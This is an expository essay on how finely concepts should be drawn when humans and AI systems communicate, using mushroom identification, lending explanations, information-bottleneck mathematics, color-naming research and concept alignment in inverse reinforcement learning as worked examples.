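# Choosing the Granularity of Concepts for Communication Between Humans and AI Systems

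## What it means to choose a level of detail for a concept

The granularity of a set of concepts is how finely it divides some part of the world. The same pet is an animal, a dog and a dalmatian, and whoever mentions it has to pick one of those words. Most people say "dog", and psychologists call this default middle level the basic level. An AI system makes the same choice when it explains something or reports on its work, and so do people when they tell it what to do. Speaker and listener can know the same words and still misunderstand each other if one of them has a broader group of things in mind than the other.

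Suppose a cook photographs a wild mushroom and asks an AI assistant what it is. The assistant correctly answers that it is an *Amanita*, but this is too general to tell the cook whether the mushroom is safe to eat, because *Amanita* is a genus of roughly 600 species. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman et al., 2026) notes that the genus includes many edible species and some of the most toxic mushrooms in the world, and that inexperienced foragers in particular find them hard to tell apart by eye. The paper describes an outbreak in northern California that led to 39 cases of poisoning, three liver transplants and four deaths in about four months.

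The answer would lead a cautious cook who already knows about the genus to throw the mushroom away, but it would not help someone unfamiliar with the genus decide what to do.

### Concepts, partitions and refinements

The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a concept as a mental representation that refers to things in the world and that people can combine with others in deliberate thought, as they combine "birds" and "flying" when they think that birds fly. Among other things, concepts sort objects into categories, which is the function that matters for questions about level of detail. Here, then, a concept means a group of things that someone treats as one kind.

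Treating a concept as a group of things captures which things a word lumps together and which it keeps apart, but it leaves out a good deal. People also have concepts of individuals, of properties such as length, and of abstract things such as numbers. They attach information to their concepts, for instance that birds typically fly, which makes a penguin an odd bird but still fully a bird. Two concepts can even pick out the same object, as when ancient Babylonian astronomers had two concepts of Venus without realizing that both referred to the same planet.

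A partition divides a set of things into groups so that each thing belongs to exactly one group. Sorting all the mushrooms in a wood by genus gives one partition, and sorting them by species gives another. The species partition refines the genus partition because it splits genera into smaller groups without mixing mushrooms from different genera. A partition that refines another is finer and has higher granularity.

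In many pairs of partitions, neither refines the other. For example, sorting mushrooms into edible and poisonous cuts across the genera, since *Amanita* has members in both groups. "Edible or poisonous" has only two groups, far fewer than the number of genera, yet it would have answered the cook's question. The species name would also have answered it, for a cook with a good field guide, because species are narrow enough to fall into one group or the other. A speaker who doesn't know what the listener needs can therefore use a finer partition to be safe, while one who does know can often use a coarse partition that makes the relevant distinction.

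People often draw the boundaries of categories in unusual places. The same encyclopedia entry describes someone moving house who starts to think in terms of "things to sell at a garage sale", a category that no taxonomy contains. "Things I can safely fry tonight" is another such category.

Biologists recognize a rank between genus and species, the section, that comes closer to the cook's needs. *Toxin Profiling of Amanita citrina and A. sinocitrina* divides the genus into eleven sections and notes that edibility is broadly similar within each. An earlier survey, *A review on the diversity, phylogeography and population genetics of Amanita mushrooms* (2015), counted seven sections and placed most of the lethal species in one, *Phalloideae*, and most of the edible ones in another, *Caesareae*. The cook would learn much more from the section name than from the genus name, but still not enough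 to judge whether a mushroom is safe to eat, because some lethal species and some edible ones belong to other sections.

A partition also always divides a particular set of things, and a group that is safe in one place may not be safe in another. Brandecker and colleagues report that many of the California patients had previously foraged similar-looking mushrooms in other countries. "Mushrooms that look like the ones we pick at home" may have been a good concept at home, but in California it also included deadly species.

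### Level, length and vagueness

A concept's level of detail is different from the length of the message, though the two are easy to confuse. "Death cap" names a single species, *Amanita phalloides*, in two words. An assistant could instead write a much longer paragraph on the genus, explaining that its members usually have white gills, leave a white spore print and often have warts on the cap, but this would not narrow down the species.

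*Making Abstraction Concrete* (Min, Hollan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an abstraction, the scheme that organizes some information, from a representation, the concrete form that makes the information perceptible. The same abstraction can appear as text or speech, and a designer can change either the abstraction or the representation without changing the other. Telling a system to "be brief" therefore does not settle how specific it should be, although more specific answers are often longer because fine distinctions tend to need more words.

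Extra words can still be useful without making the identification more specific. The reply would have been far better if the assistant had said that the mushroom was an *Amanita*, that the genus includes deadly species, and that the cook should not eat it, even though the assistant would still have identified only the genus.

Vagueness is different from coarseness. A word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings" with "Mary has many siblings". Counting settles whether the first is true, but the second can remain unclear even after the count because "many" doesn't specify a number. A coarse word need not be vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "prime number", which is general because it covers infinitely many numbers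 but has no borderline cases. "*Amanita*" is much closer to "prime number" than to "many", since an expert with the mushroom in hand can normally say whether it belongs to the genus. The cook's difficulty is that the genus is large.

People also call an answer "vague" when they only mean that it is too general. Computer scientists have a particular reason to avoid this usage, since Edsger Dijkstra, quoted by Min and colleagues, held that the purpose of abstraction was to create a new level at which one can be absolutely precise. We make a vague term more precise by setting a boundary, such as replacing "tall" with "taller than 173 cm", and we make a coarse term finer by splitting the group it covers. Sometimes a request needs both. For example, "delete the old files" doesn't specify how old the files must be or which kinds of file to delete.

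A partition puts each item in exactly one group, so it allows no borderline cases. Real vocabularies fit this description only approximately. Égré mentions that people disagree with each other, and even with themselves, about whether an elevator is a vehicle. Partitions work well as a model when most cases are clear and less well when many are borderline.

Speakers can have good reasons to use a general concept instead of a specific one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more specific a claim is, the less likely it is to be true, so speakers trade detail against the risk of being wrong. Someone who cannot remember which channel shows the weather can say "forty-something" and be right. An assistant that can recognize the genus from a photograph but not the species is in the same position, and a confident species name from it would be worse than an answer too general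 to be useful. South Korean agencies have warned that it is dangerous to rely on AI to judge whether wild mushrooms are edible, according to *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Only 17% of the country's native mushrooms are confirmed edible.

### Explanations and instructions

The difficulty in the mushroom case, where a person asks a system about the world, also arises when a system has to explain its own decisions. US regulators have already had to choose a level of detail for such explanations in lending. A lender that rejects a credit application, perhaps because a scoring model gave it a low score, must give the applicant a statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, quoted in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit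 decisions* (2022), the statement "must be specific" and give the principal reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

"Your score was too low" is true of everyone the model turned down, so it doesn't distinguish one refused applicant from another or give any of them something to act on. Under the rule, the lender has to name the factor but can leave out how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, the official commentary, which the trade association America's Credit Unions quotes in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, allows a notice to say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It is debatable whether this is the right level of detail. Most people will guess that longer residence is better, but the direction may be less obvious for other factors.

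People also choose a level of detail when they give instructions to an AI system. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) announces a tool that lets the company's AI model, Claude, read, edit and create files in a folder on the user's computer. One suggested use is reorganizing a downloads folder. Anthropic warns that Claude can take destructive actions, such as deleting files, if instructed to, and that users should give very clear guidance about such actions because Claude might misinterpret their instructions.

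When a user asks an AI system to organize a folder, the things to be grouped are possible outcomes. Many arrangements count as "organized": by project, by date, or by file type, with duplicates kept or deleted. The user may find most of them acceptable and one or two disastrous. Spelling out every move would remove the risk, but it would take about as long as doing the job by hand, and the tool is appealing because the user can make a general request.

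The same choice arises again when Claude reports on the finished work. Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop*, a short guide to the same tool, describes a user who makes a broad request and later returns to a tidy desktop and a summary of what went where. If Claude moved several hundred files, listing every move would make the one that mattered hard to find, and "I sorted everything into folders" would leave it out. A single task can therefore go wrong both because the instruction was too coarse and because the report was too coarse or too fine.

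Min and colleagues name two opposite errors. A system overshoots when it works at a coarser level than the user needs, as when a summary is so concise that the reader has to dig through the original documents. It undershoots when it works at too fine a level and leaves the user to condense a mass of detail. The researchers add that levels of abstraction form a space, not just a ladder. One summary of a document might follow its story, another its figures and a third its references, and none of these is simply a more detailed version of another. The example of edible mushrooms and genera illustrates the same point.

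A speaker and a listener can misunderstand each other about a concept even when they use a similar level of detail. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) discusses a request to make a poster more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The person asking has bold shapes and less text in mind, but the AI system produces bright colors and cartoons. Both readings fit the request and are about equally specific. A granularity mismatch, meaning a difference between the partition the speaker has in mind and the one the listener uses, is one of several sources of misunderstanding, and asking for more detail will not always reveal the cause.

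### Counting in bits

So far we have relied on judgment to decide what is "finer" or "more useful." Information theory lets us measure both, using arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

Suppose a cook finds a mushroom in a wood that has eight species, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. The first cuts the possibilities from eight to four, the second to two, and the third to one. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so the cook needs three bits to identify the species.

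This shortfall is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain someone is before hearing anything. For equally likely possibilities it is the number of times one has to halve them to get down to one. When some possibilities are likelier than others, the entropy is lower, since a good guess is easier. The general formula weights each possibility by its probability *p*:

H = sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*)

For eight species with a probability of 1/8 each, this gives 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits. For a find that is deadly with probability 9/10 and edible with probability 1/10, it gives about 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if both outcomes were equally likely.

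Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. It equals the entropy before hearing the word minus the average entropy afterwards. Suppose four of the eight species are *Amanitas* and four belong to a second genus, and each genus has one section with two edible species and one with two deadly ones. Hearing "*Amanita*" narrows the eight species to four, which reduces the uncertainty from three bits to two, so the name of the genus carries one bit about the species.

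The cook, however, wants to know whether the mushroom is edible, not which species it is. Half of the eight species are edible, so the cook needs one more bit of information. Half of the four *Amanitas* are edible too, so learning the genus doesn't reduce the cook's uncertainty.

| What the assistant names | Number of groups | Bits about the species | Bits about edibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A mushroom" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
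| The genus | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The section | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The species | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| "Edible" or "deadly" | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first four rows, each partition refines the one above it, and the number of bits in each column rises or stays the same. But the last step, from section to species, adds a bit that this cook doesn't need, though someone surveying the wood's fungi would. The two groups in the bottom row are all the cook needs. The information bottleneck is a method for finding vocabularies that make the best trade-off between the quantities in these two columns.

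The table assumes an assistant that never makes mistakes. If it says "edible" or "deadly" and is right nine times out of ten, with errors equally common in both directions, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. Its answer then provides about 0.53 bits, roughly half as much as a reliable answer. Mutual information also doesn't account for the consequences of errors. It treats calling an edible mushroom deadly, which makes the cook miss a dinner, the same as calling a deadly mushroom edible, which can destroy the cook's liver.

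Several kinds of evidence can help in choosing a level. Formal theory can show which vocabulary is best under stated assumptions about the effort it takes to use and the needs it serves. Experiments with people can test those assumptions, though usually on small, artificial tasks. Training experiments with artificial agents can show which pressures make a vocabulary finer or coarser. Measurements of AI models show how particular models behave. Observing systems in use shows what happens in practice, but generally not why.

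## Information theory: what finer concepts cost and what they gain

Finer concepts let a speaker tell a listener more, but someone has to learn the extra words and tell the cases apart, and each message has to carry more bits. In information theory, choosing a vocabulary means trading off these demands against the benefit to the listener. Claude Shannon sketched the basic version of this tradeoff for engineers in 1948 and developed it more rigorously in 1959. Researchers have since extended it and tested it on the words people use.

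### Shannon's rate-distortion function

Let X be the thing a speaker has in mind, such as the species of a mushroom, and let Z be the word the speaker chooses for it. The listener hears Z and must infer X. A distortion function, d(x, z), measures how bad it is for the listener to hear z when the speaker meant x. The distortion is the average of d(x, z) over everything the speaker might mention.

The rate-distortion function gives the lowest complexity at which a speaker can keep the distortion at or below some level D:

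R(D) = minimum of I(X;Z), over all p(z|x) for which the average of d(x, z) is at most D

The probability that the speaker uses the word z for the thing x is p(z|x), so a full table of these probabilities describes a vocabulary in use. We measure complexity by I(X;Z), the mutual information between the thing and the word. Gündüz, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Transmitting Bits*, explain that Shannon proved that R(D) is the number of bits per item a sender needs when compressing many items together. People mostly name things one at a time, so R(D) is a lower limit on the bits per item they need.

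Suppose a wood has eight equally likely species of mushroom, and each misidentification counts as one error. An assistant that must never be wrong needs 3 bits per mushroom. If it may be wrong one time in ten, it needs about 2.25 bits, and if it may be wrong half the time, about 0.6.

These figures depend on a distortion function that penalizes confusing two edible species as much as calling a deadly one edible. If we count only mistakes about edibility, a speaker can avoid all distortion with two words. The choice of distortion function therefore largely determines which concepts are good, and Shannon's theory takes that choice as given. Gündüz and colleagues think that specifying a suitable function for natural language can be extremely difficult, if not impossible.

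### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that choosing a distortion function arbitrarily means deciding arbitrarily which features matter. They replace the distortion function with a second variable, Y, representing what the listener wants to know. If X is a recording of speech, for example, Y could be the words or the speaker's identity, and a good summary of the recording would be very different in the two cases.

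The information bottleneck looks for the p(z|x) that minimizes

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

- I(X;Z) is the complexity, or how many bits the word carries about the thing.
- I(Z;Y) is the informativeness, or how many bits the word carries about what the listener wants to know.
- β (beta) is a number, zero or greater, that sets how much informativeness counts relative to complexity.

The parameter β sets how many bits of complexity one bit about the listener's question is worth. If β is 3, it is worth three. A word can never carry more information about Y than it carries about X, so when β is below 1 the added complexity always outweighs the information gained, and the best vocabulary has a single word for everything. As β grows, finer distinctions become worthwhile, provided they give the listener information about Y.

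Tishby and colleagues also derived the form that the best vocabulary must take. With logarithms in base 2, it is

p(z|x) = p(z) × 2^(−β × KL[p(y|x), p(y|z)]) / N(x, β)

where N(x, β) just makes the probabilities for each thing add up to 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures, in bits, how far the listener's beliefs about Y after hearing the word are from the beliefs of someone who knew exactly what the thing was. A speaker following this rule tends to use common words, and words that leave the listener with nearly the right beliefs. Two things with the same implications for Y get the same words, however different they are in other respects.

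The beliefs p(y|z) depend on the vocabulary we are trying to find, so the formula can't give us that vocabulary directly. Instead, we start from a guess and update each part in turn until nothing changes, which can end at a vocabulary that is good but not the best. We also need to know how X and Y are related, such as which species are deadly.

According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), researchers first chose to measure the benefit in bits by intuition, and only later connected that choice to rate-distortion theory with logarithmic loss as the distortion. Under this loss, the listener assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the loss is larger the less probability they gave to the true one.

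### What to tell a cook and a taxonomist

Another hypothetical wood has eight equally likely mushroom species, in four genera of two species each. Two of the species are deadly, and they belong to different genera. A cook wants to know whether a mushroom is edible, and a taxonomist wants to know its species.

Naming the species takes 3 bits and naming the genus takes 2. Saying "edible" or "deadly" takes less than 1 bit on average because the assistant says "deadly" only a quarter of the time. The average is 1/4 × log₂ 4 + 3/4 × log₂(4/3), or about 0.81 bits.

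This is also the cook's uncertainty before hearing anything. Either the species name or "edible or deadly" removes all of it. The genus name removes all of it for the two genera that have only edible species. For the other two, it leaves an even chance that the find is deadly, which is one bit of uncertainty. Half of all finds belong to those two genera, so the genus name leaves 0.5 bits on average and conveys 0.31 bits.

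| What the assistant names | Complexity (bits) | Bits about edibility | Cook's score at β = 3 | Taxonomist's score at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A mushroom" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The genus | 2 | 0.31 | 1.07 | −4 |
| The species | 3 | 0.81 | 0.57 | −6 |
| "Edible" or "deadly" | 0.81 | 0.81 | −1.62 | −1.62 |

The score is I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), so lower is better. For the cook, the genus name uses 1.19 more bits than "edible or deadly" and conveys 0.5 fewer bits about Y, so no value of β makes it the better choice. The species name conveys as much about Y as "edible or deadly" but uses 2.19 more bits. "Edible or deadly" is therefore best whenever β is above 1.

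Even an assistant limited to the levels of the taxonomy should never give this cook the genus. It should say "a mushroom" when β is at most about 3.7 and name the species when β is higher.

For the taxonomist, Y is the species itself, so each bit of complexity adds one bit of informativeness, and the score is (1 − β) times the complexity. When β exceeds 1, more detail always improves the score, so the species name is best. The best concepts for the same eight mushrooms therefore depend on the listener's question.

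In this example, the assistant should say nothing useful when β is below 1 and tell the listener everything relevant as soon as β exceeds 1. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove that this happens whenever X completely determines Y, as species determines edibility here. They also show that some vocabularies with the best possible trade-off are silly. An assistant could toss a coin for each mushroom, saying "edible" or "deadly" on heads and nothing on tails. Its words would carry 0.41 bits about the species and 0.41 bits about edibility, and no vocabulary of that complexity could carry more information about edibility.

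β becomes more like a dial when X leaves real uncertainty about Y. Suppose instead that four of the species are harmless, two make half of the people who eat them ill, and two make everyone ill. Y is now whether this particular cook will fall ill. If each species gets exactly one word, the best vocabulary changes as follows:

| β | Best vocabulary |
|---|---|
| Below 1.74 | One word for everything |
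| 1.74 to 2.30 | "Always harmful" and "other" |
| 2.30 to 3.21 | "Harmless" and "other" |
| Above 3.21 | "Harmless", "sometimes harmful" and "always harmful" |

At β = 2.30 the vocabulary still has two words, but the boundary between them moves, and neither the old partition nor the new one refines the other. Raising β can therefore split existing concepts or move the boundaries between them.

### Color names in 110 languages

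The best-known test of the theory on human vocabularies uses color names. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) argue that languages compress ideas into words by optimizing the bottleneck's trade-off. They used data on American English and the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialized societies named 330 color chips.

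In their model, a speaker sees a chip but doesn't register its color exactly. The speaker's meaning, X, is a bell-shaped probability distribution over similar colors. The researchers set its width to the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart. The speaker chooses a word according to how often speakers of that language use it for that chip. The listener knows these habits and infers a distribution of likely colors from the word. Y is the color itself, which X leaves uncertain, so β can act as a dial.

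The model also takes as input how often people want to talk about each color, which linguists call the need distribution. No one had recorded this, so the researchers estimated it from the naming data and averaged it over languages.

For each language, the researchers found the value of β at which the language came closest to the best possible score, then divided the remaining gap by β to measure inefficiency. A workshop version of the study, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), gives an average inefficiency of 0.18 for languages left out when estimating the need distribution. An older model, which measures complexity by counting common color words, gave 0.70. The color categories also resembled the optimal ones, with a dissimilarity of 0.18 (0 means identical), compared with 0.47 under the older model.

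The survey's languages have complexities between 0.84 and 2.65 bits, according to *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023). A language with two to six sharp, equally common color categories would have about the same complexity. A language with a separate name for each of the 330 chips would have a complexity of 8.4 bits if all the chips came up equally often. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, which replicated the result, also found that languages cluster at low values of β. People seem to manage with rather coarse color words, and researchers still disagree about why. Others have begun to give language models similar color-naming tasks.

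### Containers and animals

Color might be a special case, since people perceive it in much the same way everywhere and a few dimensions are enough to describe it. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested the theory on household containers, using the names that Dutch and French speakers gave to 192 pictures of bottles, boxes, tubes and similar objects. Another group of Dutch speakers sorted the pictures into piles, which the researchers used to estimate how similar the containers seemed.

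The inefficiency was 0.16 for Dutch and 0.18 for French among monolingual speakers. For comparison, the researchers made 10,000 hypothetical vocabularies for each language by shuffling which containers received which pattern of names. These averaged about 0.3, and all were less efficient than the real language. The result still held when the researchers assumed that people need to talk about all containers equally often, although the fit was worse. Dutch and French are closely related, so this is much weaker evidence than data from 110 languages.

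The animal study looked at how categories split as β rises. The researchers started from 113 kinds of animal, described by 757 features such as "is big" and "is edible", and computed the best vocabularies with two, three and four categories. Fish separated from other animals first, then a category of worms and insects appeared, and then birds separated from mammals. This order roughly matches one that the anthropologist Cecil Brown proposed in 1984 for how animal terms tend to appear across 144 languages. But worms and insects appeared earlier than in Brown's order, and no snake category appeared. The features came from Dutch speakers, and the data on other languages allowed only a rough comparison. The study is suggestive evidence that the theory can produce something like a taxonomy.

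### How much the efficiency of color names shows

The researchers chose β separately for each language to get the best fit, so the test measures only whether the boundaries between a language's color words are well placed given how fine the words are, not how fine they should be. However, β is only one number per language, and it has to account for the shape of every category at once. The inefficiency was also 0.18 when the researchers instead matched each language to an optimal system of the same complexity. Anyone designing an AI system would still have to choose β on some other basis, and Tishby and colleagues say that the trade-off has no single right solution.

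A more serious problem is that efficiency is easy to achieve. Carlsson and colleagues generated 800 artificial color vocabularies by picking a few colors at random and assigning the other colors to words according to how near they were to those few. All 800 were close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, and they tended to be more efficient than the human languages, though disagreement among speakers may explain some of the difference. Yet 38% were quite unlike any language in the survey. This was a harder comparison than shuffling the containers, because the artificial vocabularies grouped similar colors together. Near-optimal efficiency alone is therefore weak evidence that pressure for efficiency shaped a vocabulary, and the resemblance between human categories and the optimal ones is better evidence.

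One exception to this resemblance is the optimal system with three color words, which differs noticeably from the three-word systems that people use. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that history matters, since a language reaches its vocabulary through generations of learners. They simulated this with pairs of small neural networks, a speaker and a listener. Each new speaker learned from the previous speaker's examples, then played a game in which the listener had to pick out the color it named.

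This process produced vocabularies that were efficient and mostly similar to human ones, including in the three-word case. When the networks only learned from their predecessors and never played the game together, the vocabularies were too simple, and about 6% of them collapsed into a single word. When a single pair played the game without passing anything on, the vocabularies became more complex than human ones. The process didn't include the bottleneck's penalty on complexity, so learning alone may be enough to limit complexity.

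Others have proposed simpler explanations. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, found that networks playing a color game arrived at efficient vocabularies, and attributed this to the use of discrete words. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reports that networks learned color categories more easily the more convex the categories were. A category is convex if any color lying between two of its members also belongs to it. But Carlsson and colleagues built convex categories from hue alone, ignoring lightness, and networks learned them just as well as human categories. These hue-based categories were neither especially efficient nor human-like, so ease of learning in a single generation is at most part of the explanation.

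According to a talk abstract on the NeurIPS website, recorded changes in one language's color words over time also support the theory's predictions. All of these explanations are compatible with languages being efficient, and they differ mainly on how languages became efficient.

Which concepts are efficient also depends on how often speakers need each meaning. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues argue in *Color Naming Reflects Both Perceptual Structure and Communicative Need* that color words depend both on how people see colors and on how often they need to mention them. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, tested how much the assumed needs affect the theory's predictions. In a small artificial world where speakers needed every meaning equally often, more efficient vocabularies were also more convex, with a correlation of 0.93. In another,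 speakers mostly needed two meanings that were at opposite ends of the space but gave the listener exactly the same information, and the correlation was −0.95. The cook's two deadly species are similar, since they are far apart in the taxonomy but equivalent for the cook's purpose. An AI system that misjudges what its users usually ask about could therefore choose concepts that are efficient for the wrong needs.

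### Measuring distortion by decisions

Mutual information doesn't account for how serious a mistake is, so the bottleneck can rank a dangerous vocabulary above a safe one. Suppose that in the wood with two deadly species, the assistant's "edible" and "deadly" misclassify one species. A cautious vocabulary calls one edible species deadly, and a reckless one calls one deadly species edible. Out of every eight mushrooms, a cook who trusts the cautious vocabulary throws away one good one on average, while a cook who trusts the reckless vocabulary eats a deadly one. At β = 2 the cautious vocabulary scores 0.02 and the reckless one −0.04. Lower scores are better, so the bottleneck ranks the reckless vocabulary higher. It conveys less about edibility, but it also uses fewer bits, which more than offsets the loss in the score.

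We can fix this by returning to a distortion function and defining it as the loss from the listener's decisions. David Abel and colleagues took this approach in 2019 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by trial and error. Such a system can save effort through state abstraction, which means treating a group of situations as the same. Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), treats this as compression. Its algorithm balances how much it compresses the set of situations against how well a system can still perform using only the compressed set.

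Measuring decisions can also make concepts coarser. In the example with three grades of harm, the bottleneck assigns a separate word to "sometimes harmful" once β is above 3.21. But a cook who refuses to eat anything with a real chance of causing illness would respond the same way to "sometimes harmful" and "always harmful", so the third word is useless to that cook at any β.

Measuring misunderstanding by expected utility requires knowing what decisions the listener faces and how bad each mistake would be. An assistant answering a stranger often doesn't know this, and a vocabulary tailored to one decision may serve the next one badly. Researchers who study language also have to choose between expected utility and informativeness. *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology*, which is about words such as "must" and "may", uses expected utility in its main analysis. It then repeats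 the analysis with the information bottleneck's measure of informativeness and with other measures of complexity, including the number of words.

### The variables problem

Philosophers of science face a version of this question, called the variables problem, when they ask which variables an explanation should use. Their standard example is a pigeon trained to peck at red things. When it pecks at a scarlet card, we could say it pecked because the card was scarlet, because it was red, or because it was stimulating. All three explanations are true, but "red" seems best.

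*Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lemeire and Buijsman, 2025) discusses two earlier answers. James Woodward argues that an explanation should match the pattern of dependence. "Scarlet" fails because it suggests that the pigeon would ignore other shades of red. Thomas Blanchard argues, roughly, that we should choose the most abstract variable that doesn't lump in irrelevant alternatives. Lemeire and Buijsman object that if a pigeon pecks at both red and yellow, Blanchard's criteria favor a made-up variable, "redow", meaning "red or yellow", over saying that this card was red.

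The information bottleneck has the same problem. If X is the card and Y is whether the pigeon pecks, the best vocabulary for any β above 1 has one word for everything the pigeon pecks at and another for everything else. This vocabulary summarizes the pigeon's behavior perfectly, but as an explanation it only repeats that the pigeon pecked, much as a lender might tell rejected applicants that they belong to the group it rejects. The bottleneck is better suited to a cook who wants to know an outcome than to an applicant who wants to know why they were rejected.

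Lemeire and Buijsman's solution uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. For a concept, they take the shortest program that can tell which things fall under it. They then ask whether we can split the concept into two parts and describe each separately without needing a longer program overall. "Redow" splits into red and yellow without lengthening the program, so it isn't really one concept. "Square" doesn't split this way, because dividing squares into large and small ones adds a size limit to the program.

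To explain why a system gave a positive answer in a particular case, they look for the largest group of positive cases that includes this one and that we can't split without using extra information. The group is "red" if the pigeon pecks at every shade of red, and "scarlet" if it pecks only at scarlet. If it pecks at all bright colors, "bright" is a good concept, since a single number can measure brightness. They propose using the definition to judge methods for explaining AI systems, such as an image classifier that recognizes coffee partly by its brown color.

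The definition is hard to apply strictly. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and changing the programming language can change its value by up to a constant. Lemeire and Buijsman accept both points and suggest using the definition to compare explanations, not to find the perfect one. But the definition also requires the two descriptions to have equal length only "up to a constant", and for any single concept a large enough constant meets that requirement. Someone still has to judge which differences in length are big enough to matter.

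What counts as one concept also depends on what the person explaining can measure. Lemeire and Buijsman note that "something stimulating" could be a good explanation after all for a scientist who can see the same process in the pigeon's brain whenever it pecks. If the two deadly mushrooms have nothing in common except that they kill people, "deadly" is a list of two species. But if they contain the same toxin, a chemist can test for it, and "deadly" becomes a single concept that also explains why the cook shouldn't eat them.

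## Theories of misunderstanding between parties with different concepts

The information bottleneck finds a good vocabulary on the assumption that speaker and listener both know how that vocabulary divides things up. But real listeners interpret what the speaker says using their own divisions. This leads to misunderstandings when the two sets of divisions differ in a way that affects what the listener does next.

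### Coarser, finer and cross-cutting concepts

In the earlier example of a wood with eight mushroom species, two of the four genera each contain one edible and one deadly species. A person points to the edible species in one of these two genera and tells a robot, "Bring more like this." The person means "more edible mushrooms", which covers six species. The robot will bring whichever mushrooms it treats as the same kind as the one the person pointed to.

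| How the robot groups mushrooms | Compared with the person's partition | Species it brings | Edible species it misses | Deadly species it brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible or deadly | The same | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All mushrooms together | Coarser | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| By species | Finer | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| By genus | Cuts across | 2 | 5 | 1 |

A listener with coarser concepts than the speaker's does everything the speaker wanted and more, while a listener with finer concepts does only part of it. A listener whose partition cuts across the speaker's can make both mistakes. For example, the robot that classifies by genus misses as many edible species as the one that classifies by species, and it also brings a deadly one.

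Which reading is safer depends on the instruction, even though the finer one looks safer in the table. Suppose the person has a basket with all eight species, points to a deadly one and says, "Throw out everything like this." A robot that goes by species leaves the other deadly species in the basket. A robot that treats all mushrooms alike throws away the whole basket, which wastes the edible ones but poisons nobody. A finer reading tends to be safer when the danger is acting on the wrong thing, and a coarser one when the danger is leaving something alone.

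### Mistaking a simple picture for a preference

People also reveal what they want through their behavior. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches someone act and infers which goals would make those actions sensible. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that the system can get a person's values wrong if it ignores the concepts the person is using.

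In their example, Alice wants a cup of coffee. She much prefers a local bakery to a fast food place, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food place. An observer who knows it is unlocked, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude that she prefers the fast food place.

The standard method uses Bayes' rule. If ζ is the path the person took and R is a reward function, which says how much the person values each outcome, then

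P(R | ζ) is proportional to P(ζ | R) × P(R)

To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer assumes that the person planned using T, the true rules for where each action leads. Rane and colleagues allow the person to have planned with a simplified picture instead, which they call a construal and write as T̃. People simplify because planning in full detail takes effort. The observer now infers the preferences and the picture together:

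P(R, T̃ | ζ) is proportional to P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The researchers compared the two methods in simulated mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Three-by-three blocks of blue squares stand in the way, but a walker can pass through some of their squares, called "notches", which are a lighter blue. A walker who ignores the notches treats every block as one solid obstacle. The observer tells the squares apart, so the walker's partition is coarser than the observer's.

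The hardest case was a walker who preferred the pink goal but ignored the notches. This walker reached pink in only one of three mazes, because the other two had no route to pink except through a notch. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink. A preference for pink combined with ignorance of the notches explains all three trips, including the one to pink, which a preference for yellow would not explain.

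Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse a system could perform by ignoring construals:

gap ≤ γ × R_max × d / (1 − γ)²

Here R_max is the size of the largest reward, and d is the largest mismatch for any single action between the true rules and the person's picture of them. The discount factor γ (gamma) is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The limit is 90 × R_max × d when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 × R_max × d when γ is 0.99. The researchers conclude that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch and with the weight on future rewards.

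The simulations are better evidence than this upper limit that the problem is real. An upper limit doesn't show that a large error will happen, and this one is very loose when the mismatch is large. If a notch is open in reality but solid in the walker's picture, d is 2, its highest value. With γ at 0.9, the limit is then 180 times R_max, but the total discounted rewards of any two strategies can't differ by more than 20 times R_max.

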